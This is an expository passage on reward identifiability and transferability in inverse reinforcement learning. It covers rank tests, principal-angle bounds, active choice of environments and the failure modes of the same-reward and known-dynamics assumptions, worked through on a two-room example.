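Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent rank test. The test places the matrices I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side for each action a and stacks the results for all actions. The stacked matrix has 2n columns, but its rank is at most 2n − 1 because of the constant functions. Two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

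When only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to checking that the differences P_a1 − P_a, stacked over all other actions a, have rank n − 1. This is also the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one noisy expert, so the knight on the chessboard fails the test whatever the two discount factors are.

Rolland and colleagues prove that when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, some rewards remain hidden however many environments the observer adds. For example, an agent that enjoys sunshine for its own sake can do nothing to get more of it, so its behavior doesn't reveal that preference.

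Experts' behaviour can be predicted even when the reward is not identified. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with two experts correctly predicts a third expert's behaviour if and only if observing the third would not narrow the set of compatible rewards. In one of their tests, wind pushed an agent around a grid, and the agent could not affect the wind's direction. After four experts with different wind distributions, observing more such experts would not have narrowed the set further. The recovered reward was wrong, but its optimal policy was correct for a new wind distribution. The same reward might fail in an environment where the agent could influence the wind.

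A similar test applies to a single noisy expert in a task of fixed length. Shehab and colleagues write the equations for all T steps as one matrix. If the reward does not change over time, the unknowns are nk rewards and nT values. The expert's policy then determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank nk + nT − 1. In the two-room example with two steps, the matrix is 8 by 8 and has the required rank of 7.

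Estimated transition probabilities can make a rank test misleading. Suppose an observer estimates the same slippery grid twice, from separate records. The two estimates differ slightly by chance and will usually pass the test, although there is only one environment. Rolland and colleagues therefore require a margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. (The smallest singular value is always zero because of the constants.)

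### Nearly identical environments

An exact rank test is also too weak when the observer knows the transition probabilities but has to estimate the policies. Suppose the two agents in the rooms have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, and their log odds of going right are 0.90 and 0.89. The difference between the log odds divided by 0.01 gives h = 1. If the observer estimates the log odds as 0.89 and 0.90, h comes out as −1, and the observer concludes that the agents dislike the right room and strongly like the button.

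*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of two environments, each with two states, that differ only in their transition probabilities. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state raises the chance of staying there by β. The pair passes the rank test for every β above zero, but for small β both experts choose almost at random, and the reverse of the true reward explains their behavior almost as well as the true one. At β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the expert in the second environment picks the better action in 50.2% of its visits to that state, while an expert with the opposite reward would pick it in 49.8%. An observer needs about 200,000 visits to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

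The paper measures this problem with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to subspaces of higher dimension. In each environment, the shaping terms form an n-dimensional subspace of the reward space. An expert's behaviour shows that the reward lies on a particular parallel copy of that subspace, so with two experts, it must lie where the two copies meet. Small errors move this intersection much further when the copies are nearly parallel than when they cross at a wide angle.

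The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle is positive.

The table shows three ways to supplement the record of the first agent, which has γ = 0.9 and the original controls. The results are for an observer who estimates each agent's log odds with a standard error of 0.01, which requires up to 49,000 recorded moves per agent.

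| Second agent | Second principal angle θ | Standard error of h |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.89, same controls | 0.3° | 1.4 |
| γ = 0.5, same controls | 15° | 0.035 |
| γ = 0.9, swapped controls | 84° | 0.008 |

All three pairs pass the rank test. The first row would need about 1,600 times as much data to match the precision of the second.

The paper's main guarantee concerns environments with the same discount factor and different transition probabilities. Suppose both experts lose at most ε̂ under the recovered reward. In any other environment, an agent that follows that reward then loses at most

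ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

under the true one, where η and σ depend on the noise model and the size of the problem. The proof first shows that the recovered reward is close to the true one up to shaping in each of the two environments. Trigonometry then limits how far apart the two rewards can be when the shaping subspaces meet at the angle θ. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large.

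The constants make the bound too pessimistic to use directly. For entropy-regularised experts, it contains the factors k^(2+H) and exp(2RH/λ), where H = 1/(1 − γ) and R is the largest possible reward. In the two rooms with R = λ = 1, these are 4,096 and about 485 million. The bound would be informative only if the experts were optimal under the recovered reward to within less than a trillionth, but the table shows that ordinary amounts of data can be enough. The paper presents its bounds as sufficient conditions for the worst case. Its experiments support the role of the angle. Two experts crossed a grid with winds from different directions, and stronger winds widened the angle between their environments. As the angle widened, the recovered reward worked better under a third wind direction and with rearranged controls.

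### Choosing environments for noisy experts

If expert demonstrations are hard to obtain and environments are easy to change, the observer can choose the environments that complement each other best. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a method for a fixed list of environments. It first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment in which the expert's behaviour would add the most to what the observer already knows. The paper proves that the worst loss over the list then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. An environment outside the list has an additional error that no amount of data removes, caused by aspects of the reward that affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments.

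In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial round had the same worst-case loss after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn had after 100. This version often chose mazes with walls around every goal. An expert in such a maze moves at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

### The same reward and a known environment

All of these methods assume that the expert has the same reward in every environment. An observer can partly test this assumption, because the linear system may have no solution. On the 16-by-16 grid with five actions, there are 1,280 equations, and adjusting the two value functions can satisfy at most 511 independent ones. The two policies must meet the remaining 769 conditions if they share a reward. None of these conditions holds exactly with estimated policies, so the observer has to judge whether the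 mismatch is larger than sampling error would explain.

However, a change of reward can pass all these tests if it is the sum of a shaping term from one environment and a shaping term from the other. Suppose the agent in the two rooms values the right room at 1 under the original controls but at 0.5 after someone swaps them. Its log odds of pressing "go right" are then 0.9 and −0.45. The observer solves b + 0.9h = 0.9 and b − 0.9h = −0.45, and finds h = 0.75 and b = 0.225. The equations are consistent, but the agent never had this reward and never cared about the button.

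Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, which is common in economics. This avoids comparing different people, but the expert's preferences can change too. Shehab and colleagues allow for this in a single environment by looking for the reward that changes least often. An observer who allows the reward and the environment to change at once can no longer use the comparison that identified the reward.

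The other assumption is that the expert knows how each environment works. If the agent does not notice that someone has swapped the controls, it keeps pressing "go right" 71% of the time, so b − 0.9h = 0.9 as well as b + 0.9h = 0.9. The only solution is h = 0 and b = 0.9, which is a multiple of the copying reward. The observer therefore finds a unique reward that fits the behaviour in both environments but is entirely wrong, even though the environments are very different.

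Both papers on transfer extend their guarantees to experts who are not quite optimal, with an additional error that depends on how much the experts lose. An agent that overlooks the swap loses about 3.8 out of a maximum reward of 10, so the guarantee is weak in that case. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites several attempts to drop the assumption, including methods that estimate the reward and the dynamics together and a method for experts with biased beliefs about the dynamics. But modeling the agent's beliefs adds unknowns. If the agent thinks the controls are swapped with probability q, its log odds after the swap are b + 0.9(1 − 2q)h, and the observer has only two equations for the three unknowns b, h and q.

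A longer record can help if the agent gradually learns what the controls do, because its odds will then shift after the swap unless h is zero.
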